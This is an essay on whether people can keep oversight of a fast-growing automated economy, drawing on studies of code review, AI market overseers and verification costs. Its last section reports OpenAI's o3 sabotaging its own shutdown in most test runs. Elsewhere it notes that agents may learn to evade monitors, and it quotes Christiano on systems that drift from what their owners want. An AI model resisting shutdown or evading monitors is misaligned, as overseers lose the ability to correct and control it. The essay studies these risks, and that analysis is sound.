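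Automation itself adds to the pressure, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that once AI-run operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. In their account, the software first writes emails, then runs projects, and later runs departments and supply chains that no manager could follow, until switching it off would be like switching off the electricity grid.

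Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument to governments. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be weaker than its rivals, so its leaders would feel they had no choice but to keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose authority through small decisions, each of which saves time or money. The same could happen to economic policy in Critch's story when regulators demand more detailed reports from automated firms. If the firms produce millions of reports, a program will have to read them.

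They offer no data for this. The military case is stronger than the economic one, because a country that loses a war can't recover by adopting better software the following year. MacAskill also expects governments to hand over work later than firms.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) suggests that human oversight can weaken even when a firm faces no pressure from faster competitors. It models a human chief executive who can consult an AI privately. She needs her directors' advice less, so she has less reason to share information with them. Firms respond by choosing less independent boards, with whom she will be more open, but these boards monitor her less and dismiss her less often. In the model, directors who use AI themselves can undo some of the damage. The paper is theoretical and covers only the relationship between a chief executive and her board.

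### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what happens to human checks when output rises quickly. It covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the program.

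The company reached its goal after ten months. Active developers had opened an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025, and by April 2026 they were opening 44. Not all of the rise was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised output by about 46 percent, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

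With more people using AI, the company's pull requests tripled, but its number of reviewers rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to AI for reviewing as well.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

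Since the total tripled, these shares imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself.

This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predict, with AI reviewers brought in to keep up with AI authors. But the immediate cause was a company target based on the number of merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. Competition from rivals may have led the company to set the target, but the researchers didn't study that. Managers who set such targets can push people out of decisions without intending to.

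The company had little visible reason to regret it. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures miss defects, failures in use and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and some problems will take longer to find if fewer people read the code.

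The company was also unusually well placed to gain from AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and it had many new programs, where the gains were largest. In programs begun before 2022, output rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

Public code shows a similar decline in human review, mainly where automation has gone furthest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public GitHub code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed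 them. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. It had been about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these people already had little of their code reviewed.

### Approving without checking

A recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully and found nothing wrong. But with twice the work and the same working day, they probably didn't read everything as closely as before.

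Reviewers seem to have run short of time for all pull requests, whether or not AI wrote them. Too much trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because among pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others and wrote about 9 percent more comments on them. The annotation experiment described earlier, in which extra effort discouraged corrections, also fits a shortage of time.

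Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, are a more worrying example. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI ended without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own the part of the program they were changing. These contributors probably knew the code less well, yet their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of the project's core members. The reverse was true of pull requests written by people alone. Somebody may have read the changes without leaving a record, which the study couldn't detect.

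Companies that sell AI tools can decide for many users at once how often the tools ask for approval. The Daily AI Digest's newsletter *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported such a change to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. From 14 August, subscribers to several plans would no longer have to approve every action by default. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, would approve most of them. Users who had been clicking "yes" without reading lose very little, and the classifier may catch more risky actions than they did. But users who had been reading each request lose that check unless they change the setting.

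Another of Critch's stories gives an extreme example of human approval that changes nothing. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, while in the other people decide but are instructed to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts the same war in either version. An official who must approve whatever a forecasting program recommends would have just as little effect on economic policy.

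### How much firms have delegated so far

Businesses already use AI more for automation than for advice, at least in the data that AI companies publish. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that when businesses connected their own software to its Claude models through an API, 77 percent of the use followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on its chat website. Anthropic also surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and 57 percent said their organisations used agents for work beyond chat and single-step tasks.

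Anthropic sells these systems, and neither figure separates minor decisions from major ones. A firm that lets an agent sort invoices hasn't given up control of its investments. People who talk to the models directly also keep more control. According to an article on Webull, an investing site, Stanford researchers studied conversations with Claude and found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted its answers instead of copying them. But these conversations don't include the automated requests that firms send through an API, where a person may never see the answer.

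Anthropic's research is a more advanced case. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, by the company's account, Claude writes most of its code, although no AI system can yet design its successor without people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work, the same bottleneck as at the company in He's study. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as before, but The Decoder cautions that the real productivity gain is unclear. A company in this position has a reason to review less, and a rival that reviews less might overtake it.

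Anthropic has also described the wider dilemma in almost the same terms as Critch. The Next Web reports its view that if one company paused AI development alone, this would only change who leads, so Anthropic called for a way to verify that several companies in several countries were slowing down together. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because the argument also gives it a reason to keep going in the meantime. But it does suggest that people who run a leading firm think about their competitors as the directors in Critch's story do.

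### What keeps people in

Several forces favor keeping people involved. Customers may refuse to deal with a firm that lets software make decisions about their health or savings, or may pay extra for a person who will take responsibility for the result. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes pushed firms to improve safety, and that its effects vary by industry. A firm that checks its work can win business when buyers can see that it does, but this is less likely when they can't, as with the code inside an app.

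Customers also limit the value of speed because they take time to choose. Demirer and colleagues found that developers published more apps when they used AI, but total use of new apps didn't rise. A firm gains little by making a hundred product decisions a day instead of ten if its customers notice only one.

The law requires a person's approval for some decisions, and such a rule can help the firms it slows down. The directors in Critch's story want to keep their check-ins, and a rule that bound every board would let them do so without falling behind. But in his second version of the story, countries with looser rules attract the business. That threat is greater for trading and software, which can move abroad in a day, than for power stations and hospitals, which have to be near the people who use them.

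Even without a law, firms have a reason to keep people in decisions where a mistake would cost more than a delay. A utility that builds a hundred power stations to one design can justify months of human review, since a flaw would affect all of them and the stations take years to build anyway. A program that rewrites an advertisement can try a new version every minute and withdraw the bad ones. People are therefore likely to stop making small, frequent and reversible decisions long before they stop making large ones. The danger is that many small decisions can add up to a large one, as Knight's 4 million trades did.

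Liability reduces the private gain that Catalini and colleagues say firms get from skipping human review, because it makes a firm pay for harm it does to others. But someone has to trace the harm to a particular firm, which is difficult when many programs cause it by reacting to one another, as in the crash of 2010. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. One with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether its software does $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so liability alone gives it little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

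## Would people lose control of results, or only of details?

Rules that keep people involved in economic decisions protect very little if people never controlled the economy. Nobody understands or directs the whole economy today. A baker doesn't know who grew her wheat or who refined the diesel for the tractor, and no government official does either, but she still gets her flour. If the economy can supply her when millions of strangers make the decisions, it may also do so when machines make them.

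### What a buyer of tin needs to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why the arrangement works. He wrote that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge can't usefully report it to a planning office, because turning it into statistics removes the details.

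Prices let people act on this knowledge without reporting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because somebody has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone, and buyers don't need to know which. As the price rises, those who can most easily manage with less tin buy less and makers of substitutes produce more, which also affects people who have never thought about tin.

Hayek also held that economic problems arise only because things change, since a planner could otherwise keep using the same plan. By this reasoning, an economy that doubled every year would be harder to run from the centre than today's, and prices would matter more. The argument also holds if the buyer of tin is a purchasing program, which can detect a higher price and switch to aluminium within a second.

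People have never had an overview of the economy, so they can't lose one. They do have some control of results, because they can usually get flour, change bakers and vote for rules about what goes into bread.

Hayek's argument doesn't show that people would keep control of results. Prices direct production towards whoever has money to spend. A rise in the price of tin means buyers will pay more for it, whether they want it for soup cans or for machines that build other machines. If people's share of all spending fell to 1 percent, prices could coordinate the economy as well as before, but most of what it produced would be for other buyers.

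### Workers and customers

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies have mostly produced for people so far because an economy that neglected them would soon run short of workers and customers. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit, and she has money to spend because she does useful work too. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent.

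Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this dependence on people from the influence that people use on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and votes. They think the dependence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. Even cruel regimes needed people, which limited how badly those regimes could treat them without collapsing. If machines did the work, strikes would lose their force, and people without wages would also matter less as customers.

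The paper describes two possible outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly, but machines use most resources for purposes that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer choose what most resources are used for. Someone with ten times as much to spend might disagree, as long as whoever controls the other resources doesn't interfere with her life.

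In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because serving machines pays better. Markets might also become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate.

The danger from rising resource prices depends on who owns the resources. If automated firms bid up the price of farmland 100-fold, a tenant may no longer be able to afford food, but someone who owns a field could still feed herself and would be rich. The danger that companies will stop serving people is smaller as long as people have money. If the economy grew 100-fold and people accounted for 1 percent of spending, sellers would still earn at least as much from them as they do now.

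Retired people are a partial counterexample to the argument. They produce little, yet firms make hearing aids for them and governments are careful about their pensions, because they have savings and votes. But they live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire one day, and there has never been an economy in which everyone was a pensioner.

People might also get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers who judged the change by their pay would have no reason to object until late in the process.

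### Steel and mining robots

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined an economy that serves nobody. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

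The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, companies could keep opening mines and building factories indefinitely without serving any human purpose.

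Alexander's simplest example has two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they can expand together whether or not any person wants steel or robots. This is physically plausible. It is a simplified version of the economy Binder calculated, in which industries make their own machine workers.

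It is harder to see who would set up such a loop, as Alexander himself objects. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, which means every chain should lead back to human demand. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have no reason to. Ownership also leads back to people, because even if a company is owned by a fund that another fund owns, a person put in the first money. A philanthropist might leave a fortune to an automated charity that pursued mathematics for its own sake, but the charity would control only what its money could buy. The loop would also need ore and land, and if people own these, it would have to pay them in something they want.

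The remaining possibility is that people lose control by accident. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a raw-materials firm and the nearest human customer, each slightly out of line with what the next one wants. If every layer preserved 99 percent of the customer's purpose, about 37 percent would remain after all hundred, and at 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent would. As a real example, he gives a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean, though he wasn't sure whose needs that served.

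This multiplication probably overstates the problem in ordinary supply chains, because customers correct mistakes. A battery maker that receives the wrong metal sends it back, and a driver with a bad battery buys a different car next time. These corrections depend on a final customer who notices the fault and can refuse to pay. They do little for people outside the chain, such as those living downstream of the mine.

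Even if every chain leads back to human demand, that demand may come from very few people. One reader of the essay replied that if almost everyone became obsolete, a few million extremely wealthy people, the owners of the first AI systems, would remain as consumers. An economy that served only them would have a human purpose without helping anyone else. Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen some shares. He thought the scenario unlikely, because he expected a superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy.

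For years, a closed loop would look much like a boom that people will eventually enjoy, because any economy that doubles every year has to make a great deal of steel, robots and power stations. The two differ in whether the owners can stop reinvesting and take the proceeds.

### Would a loyal company stop serving its owners?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is Critch's story of automated companies that trade mainly with one another until people can't survive. Critch loosely described each company's goal as maximising production. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked why a company would have that goal if it was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything, join the same network and produce as much as possible, but for its shareholders.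 If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. In his story, every board lets its company become slightly less faithful in return for speed, while wishing that other boards would stop. Alignment erodes even though an owner approves each step. The companies manage to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

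Christiano was willing to measure alignment by degrees, but he thought these companies had very little of it. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or when it takes people's property and won't give it back when they ask. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned, though he thought AI also posed dangers that alignment wouldn't remove.

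Christiano and Critch were partly arguing about a word, but the answer affects what people should work on. If Christiano is right, making each AI system faithful to its owner would prevent this disaster. Critch expected technology companies to pay for that work anyway, since they want their systems to do what they are told. He thought extra researchers would achieve more by helping competitors reach agreements.

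Another reader described a case where two nearly aligned systems do enormous harm. Each gives 90 percent weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources. If each simply plays its best response to the other, they might compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. The reader also thought this might not happen, because a very capable system should be good at making deals, and one that was bad at them would probably gain fewer resources.

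### The cost of spending money on people

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about competition. Critch feared that organisations that aimed only to acquire more would outgrow those that also valued something else. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the world reinvested 99 percent of its income on average and one group reinvested only 95 percent, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, so his estimate was, if anything, too pessimistic.

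The result is very different for people who spend more. If an owner reinvests a share *s* of her income and the economy grows 100-fold, the fraction of her original share that she keeps is

100^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

| Share of income the owner reinvests | Her wealth compared with the start | Her share of all wealth compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | ×83 | 83% |
| 80% | ×41 | 41% |
| 50% | ×10 | 10% |
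| 20% | ×2.5 | 2.5% |

If output grows 100-fold, an owner who spends half her income ends up ten times richer, but with a tenth of her former share. She loses relative power even if machines do not misbehave. Growth of that size takes a century if output doubles every 15 years, but less than seven years if it doubles every year.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried more about the early years. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture forms that cares more about efficiency, and its automated companies make that society more productive. The other society feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow, with each shift too small to alarm the leaders.

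Christiano asked why the subculture would beat people who cared about human welfare but invested just as much. Critch replied that people who want influence would often find it easiest to invest in the efficient companies or copy them. He added that groups with one simple aim might cooperate better than groups with many different aims.

Christiano couldn't see why such companies would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for them, and charging would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But companies that serve people could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to companies that don't. The exchange ended without agreement, and Critch had not identified a competitive disadvantage from caring about people that was large enough to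 lead to the outcome he described.

But Christiano's calculation includes only the money spent on people. Waiting for their approval can cost far more, as it did for the cautious investment fund that fell behind its faster rival. People may therefore be able to keep benefiting from an automated economy at little cost, even where supervising it is too expensive. One reader guessed that Christiano and Critch disagreed because Christiano expected supervision to become harder as AI improved, while Critch expected it to stay fairly easy but become too slow to compete.

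### Living on capital

Hanson expected people to live comfortably on their investments while machines made the key decisions. They would be beneficiaries without being supervisors.

Fast growth makes it easier to start living off investments. Someone who spends $50,000 a year needs $1 million to live on a 5 percent return without using up her capital. At 30 percent she needs about $167,000, and if her money doubles every year she needs only $50,000. This assumes that returns rise with growth while her living costs stay the same.

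A person with no capital earns no investment income, however high the rate of return, and many people own little besides their ability to work. Governments could support them through taxes, which would take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. Paying everyone today's average income would take half of output after the first doubling, but only 1 percent once the economy had grown 100-fold. The hardest period would come early if wages collapsed before output had grown much.

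Property also has to stay secure. Christiano pointed out that taxes and wars move far more wealth than differences in saving do. A government can seize in a day all the wealth that a family would lose only gradually by overspending. As people stopped working, whoever controlled the machines would need their goodwill less, and the land and shares people owned would become more valuable and so more tempting to take.

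Owners must be able to tell whether a company is serving them. One simple test is whether it pays out when they ask. A company that does so every time is serving them in at least one respect, whereas one that always finds a reason to reinvest may not be. But the test misses other kinds of harm. As one reader of Critch's post noted, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by making him dependent on it as a customer and then exploiting him. It can also ruin a rival whose shares he owns. A machine that maximised the share price as instructed could harm shareholders in all these ways.

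Shareholders therefore need a government that acts on such harms and still answers to people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would continue to do both. States have depended on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and partly for that reason have educated them and extended their political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, and the companies could use their wealth to influence it. States' past dependence on citizens helps explain why rulers granted rights, but it is weaker evidence that rulers could take rights away from people who already vote and would resist losing them.

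A government also has to be able to enforce its rules. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander describes an automated taxi service with no offices or managers, which pays strangers to run its program on their computers. Officials could arrest the programmer, but they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service. His example is software, but fast growth in physical output needs steel mills and power stations, which inspectors can find.

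### When leaving the loop does harm

People can safely stop taking part in decisions when they can judge the results without following the steps behind them, and can change supplier or get a refund before the damage is serious. Coffee drinkers already do this. Shareholders in an automated company could too, if it paid out on request, faced competition and obeyed laws against pollution. The speed of growth makes little difference to people in this position as long as they learn of a bad result in time to act.

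Leaving decisions to machines becomes a problem when results get worse in ways that are hard to notice, or when somebody else bears the harm. If pricing software made German drivers pay slightly more for petrol, they lost some control of a result although nothing had visibly gone wrong. Relative disempowerment is a larger loss of the same kind. People could live well and still lose their say over how the economy uses most of its land and energy.

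A catastrophe would require people to lose their property, or the food, water and air they need, with no government, competitor or loyal machine able to restore them. A long relative decline wouldn't cause this by itself, but it would leave people more vulnerable to it. People who own 1 percent of everything and do none of the work have little to bargain with if those who control the rest, whether people or machines, stop respecting their rights. They would have to secure those rights while they still had influence, and fast growth would give them less time to do so.

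## Could automated overseers and advisers keep up on people's behalf?

People don't have to watch every transaction if software can do it for them. Stock markets already rely on such software because nobody could approve thousands of orders a second by hand.

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, a broker's software must reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a credit or capital limit that people have set in advance. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. At the fastest firms these checks take millionths of a second. People receive reports of the trades straight afterwards, and the chief executive has to certify the system every year. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million,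 so requiring these checks by law doesn't guarantee that they work.

A broker's checks cover only its own orders. To find trouble that spreads across firms, regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC in 2012 ordered the exchanges to build. Berman had wanted a single record of this kind after the 2010 crash. It tracks each order for US shares and options from the broker that receives it until the order is traded or cancelled. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, firms report by 8 a.m. the next trading day, and regulators get corrected data on the fifth day. Their software then searches for signs of manipulation, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. The record doesn't include futures, so it wouldn't have shown the E-mini sale that set off the crash.

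Supervisors have also begun to use newer AI. The SEC set up a task force in August 2025 to bring it into the agency's work. These tools can search documents or pick out unusual trades, but an official still decides how to respond. Existing oversight is therefore either fast and simple, like the brokers' limits, or thorough and slow, like an investigation of audit data.

### A suspicious order for gloves

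*Virtual Agent Economies*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes a three-layer system that would combine speed with judgement. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or danger to the whole market. Automated adjudicators would review the flagged cases and could temporarily freeze an account or transaction while they gathered evidence. Human experts would see only especially complex, new or important cases.

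Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders $400,000 of surgical gloves at five times last month's price, from a supplier that registered yesterday. An overseer compares the order with recent prices and flags it in a fraction of a second. An adjudicator then holds the payment, checks the supplier's credentials and looks for similar orders. If a factory fire has made gloves expensive everywhere, the adjudicator releases the payment a few seconds later without needing to notify anyone.

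But suppose the adjudicator finds that since yesterday the supplier has sold gloves to 40 hospitals that all use the same purchasing agent, and has shipped nothing. It passes the case to a human expert, who reads the record and decides whether to cancel the sales, revoke the supplier's credentials and warn other hospitals.

The hold is the main safeguard here because it keeps the money from moving while the expert thinks at her normal speed. But if the supplier turns out to be honest, the hold has made 40 hospitals wait for gloves they needed. Holding a payment for a day is usually tolerable, but holding a delivery of oxygen or electricity may do more harm than the fraud.

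The experts also need a reliable record of what happened, so the proposal includes tamper-proof ledgers and audit trails in a standard format. These would help them distinguish between possible causes of a problem, such as a fault in the underlying AI model, a malicious user request, an attack by another agent, or trouble that arises only when agents interact. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. The paper recommends testing it first on a small scale, such as on a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

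The three layers would greatly reduce the number of people needed, but growth could cancel that reduction. Suppose a market handles a billion transactions a day and the overseers flag one in 10,000. If the adjudicators settle 99 percent of these, people have 1,000 cases a day to decide, which takes 125 people at an hour per case. If transactions and strange cases both doubled every year, the market would need 4,000 people after five years and 128,000 after ten.

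Automated adjudicators that settled 99.9 percent of flagged cases would cut the staff by nine-tenths. That would offset a little over three years of growth if the number of cases doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every three months. To keep the human workload manageable, the software would have to improve as fast as the number of unusual cases grew. This is easier if most of the growth consists of familiar transactions, which should produce fewer surprises over time.

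### Whose agent is it?

The expert in this example can do little if she doesn't know who controls the supplier's agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that markets depend on institutions that people take for granted and AI agents don't yet have, such as legal identity. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects partly to tax them, and today a company must register with a state before it can sue in that state's courts.

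The simplest arrangement would be to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. An agent could instead be a legal person like a corporation, with its own assets for a court to seize. But it couldn't pay for more damage than those assets covered, so it would also need insurance or a large deposit.

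Hadfield and Koh raise similar questions about keeping lasting records of agents' past dealings. Such records make it hard for cheats to get new customers. But a permanent blacklist could also exclude an agent that broke one contract by accident, and records are of little use if agents can falsify them. Governments might also license agents for work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and allow them to trade only on platforms where regulators can monitor them.

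Regulators would also need to know more about the AI models. They can judge a car by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh think that evaluating a leading AI model also requires information about its data and training, which companies keep secret. Regulators can't build their own copy to study, because training one costs too much.

These institutions would make automated overseers more effective, since an overseer could check an agent's licence to see what it may do, and a court could check the agent's registration to see who has to pay. But legislators and agencies would have to create them at the usual speed, which can mean years for each contested rule. The institutions would be much easier to set up before growth accelerated than during a boom.

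### The cost of checking

Even with good records and clear liability, someone has to judge whether an agent's work is any good. Catalini and colleagues model this problem by arranging tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). The simplest version of their model has two costs for each task:

cost of automating = *i* / *K*

cost of checking = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* is computing power, including the knowledge that machines can use. *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, and *S* is the expert's experience, which helps her spot it sooner. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its budget, *B*.

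Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, her experience lets her recognise mistakes in a tenth of the time they take to show (*S* = 10), and the firm will spend up to $500 on a check. The firm can afford to check any task whose mistakes show within 50 hours. That includes a program that crashes when run, but not an investment that takes five years to go bad. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the 50-hour limit. If machines take over the junior work that gives experts their experience, *S* might fall to 5 and the limit to 25 hours.

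The model then estimates how much agent work consumes resources without giving people what they want:

bad work = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

*L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share that people can check, and *τ* measures how well the agents do what people want. Suppose *τ* is 0.9, agents do 1,000 units of work and people check 600. A tenth of the 400 unchecked units, or 40, are bad. If agents then do ten times as much work and people still check 600 units, the bad work grows more than 23-fold, to 940 units.

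Much of this bad work would look good at first. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes every test but contains a security hole. Teaching software might please pupils by giving them the answers, and an investment fund might earn steady returns by taking risks that will eventually ruin it. All three add to measured output long before anyone discovers the damage, so measured output can rise while the real value of what is produced falls.

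The model rests on strong assumptions. It takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and none of its numbers are estimated from data. It also calculates the cost of checking as if the expert were responsible for the whole wait, so mistakes that are slow to appear are expensive to check by assumption.

More seriously, the equation for total output counts agent work only if people can check it. In the example, 8,460 of the 9,400 unchecked units do what people want, yet the equation gives them no value. The equation therefore can't produce the boom in unchecked output that the text describes, and it undervalues unchecked work. A firm can reasonably accept unchecked work when mistakes are small and rare, but not when one mistake could ruin the firm or injure other people.

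Firms can also choose work that is easier to check. People can verify a mathematical proof without knowing how a machine found it. Catalini and colleagues contrast such cases with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Liability helps by raising the amount a firm is willing to spend on checks. If the firm in the example would pay $5,000 for a check instead of $500, it could check tasks whose mistakes take up to 500 hours to appear.

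### Overseers that fail together

Machines could do the checking too, and its cost would then fall with the price of computing. The model allows for this but assumes that an AI worker and its AI checker share many blind spots. It represents the resulting damage with a multiplier "much greater than one", which the researchers don't estimate. If the true multiplier were close to one, machine checking would solve most of the problem.

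A simple calculation shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose each overseer misses 1 percent of faults. If two overseers miss faults independently, both miss the same fault only once in 10,000. Now suppose a share *c* of each one's misses has a common cause that affects them both. With *p* for each overseer's chance of missing a fault, the chance that both miss it is

*c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

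| Share of misses with a common cause | Two overseers both miss | Three overseers all miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 200 |

If half the misses have a common cause, a pair of overseers lets through 5,000 faults in every million, compared with 100 if their misses were independent. Adding a third overseer with the same weakness makes almost no difference. Even with a 5 percent overlap, the pair lets through nearly six times as many faults as an independent pair would.

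The cheapest way to add an overseer is to run another copy of the same model, but a copy is also the most likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Overseers from different developers might make fewer of the same mistakes, though developers often train their models on similar data. A fixed spending limit is less capable than either, but it fails for different reasons, and a persuasive message can't override it.

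*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Anthropic tried again later in 2025 with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

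Anthropic had changed several things at once, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the AI chief executive. The models were also from 2025, and newer ones may run a shop better. But the supervisor did not prevent losses when the agents served a different group of customers. A rule against selling anything below cost would have prevented the loss on the PlayStation.

Agents may also learn to evade their monitors, so overseers might do worse in practice than in tests. A human expert at the top of the system helps less than it seems, because she sees only what the software sends her and won't hear about faults the overseers miss. People could also review a random sample of the transactions that the overseers passed, which would reveal common errors but probably miss rare disasters.

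### Switching off and undoing

Once an overseer has found a fault, someone or something still has to stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, will always work for agents that act very fast and deal with other agents. A shutdown needs a trigger that somebody has thought of in advance. A trigger that monitored each program for odd behaviour might never have fired in the crash of 2010.

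Shutting down an agent can also hurt others that depend on it. Suppose one agent buys copper, another has it made into cable, and a third has the cable installed in a hospital. An overseer then discovers that the first agent paid with money from a stolen account. If the overseer switches off the first agent, the cable maker runs out of copper. If it reverses the payment, the copper seller loses the money and can't get the copper back without pulling cable out of the hospital's walls.

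A rollback can restore an account balance, but other agents may already have acted on the old one. The faster the agents trade, the further the consequences spread. If each transaction leads to two more within a minute, one bad sale grows into about 2,000 linked transactions after ten minutes and 2 million after 20. Holding the sale at the start is far easier than undoing everything that followed. If a rollback restores the same faulty software, that software may also repeat the mistake.

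The agent might also interfere with the shutdown. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It did so in only seven when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These results come from one older model doing artificial tasks, but they suggest that a shutdown mechanism should be outside the agent's reach.

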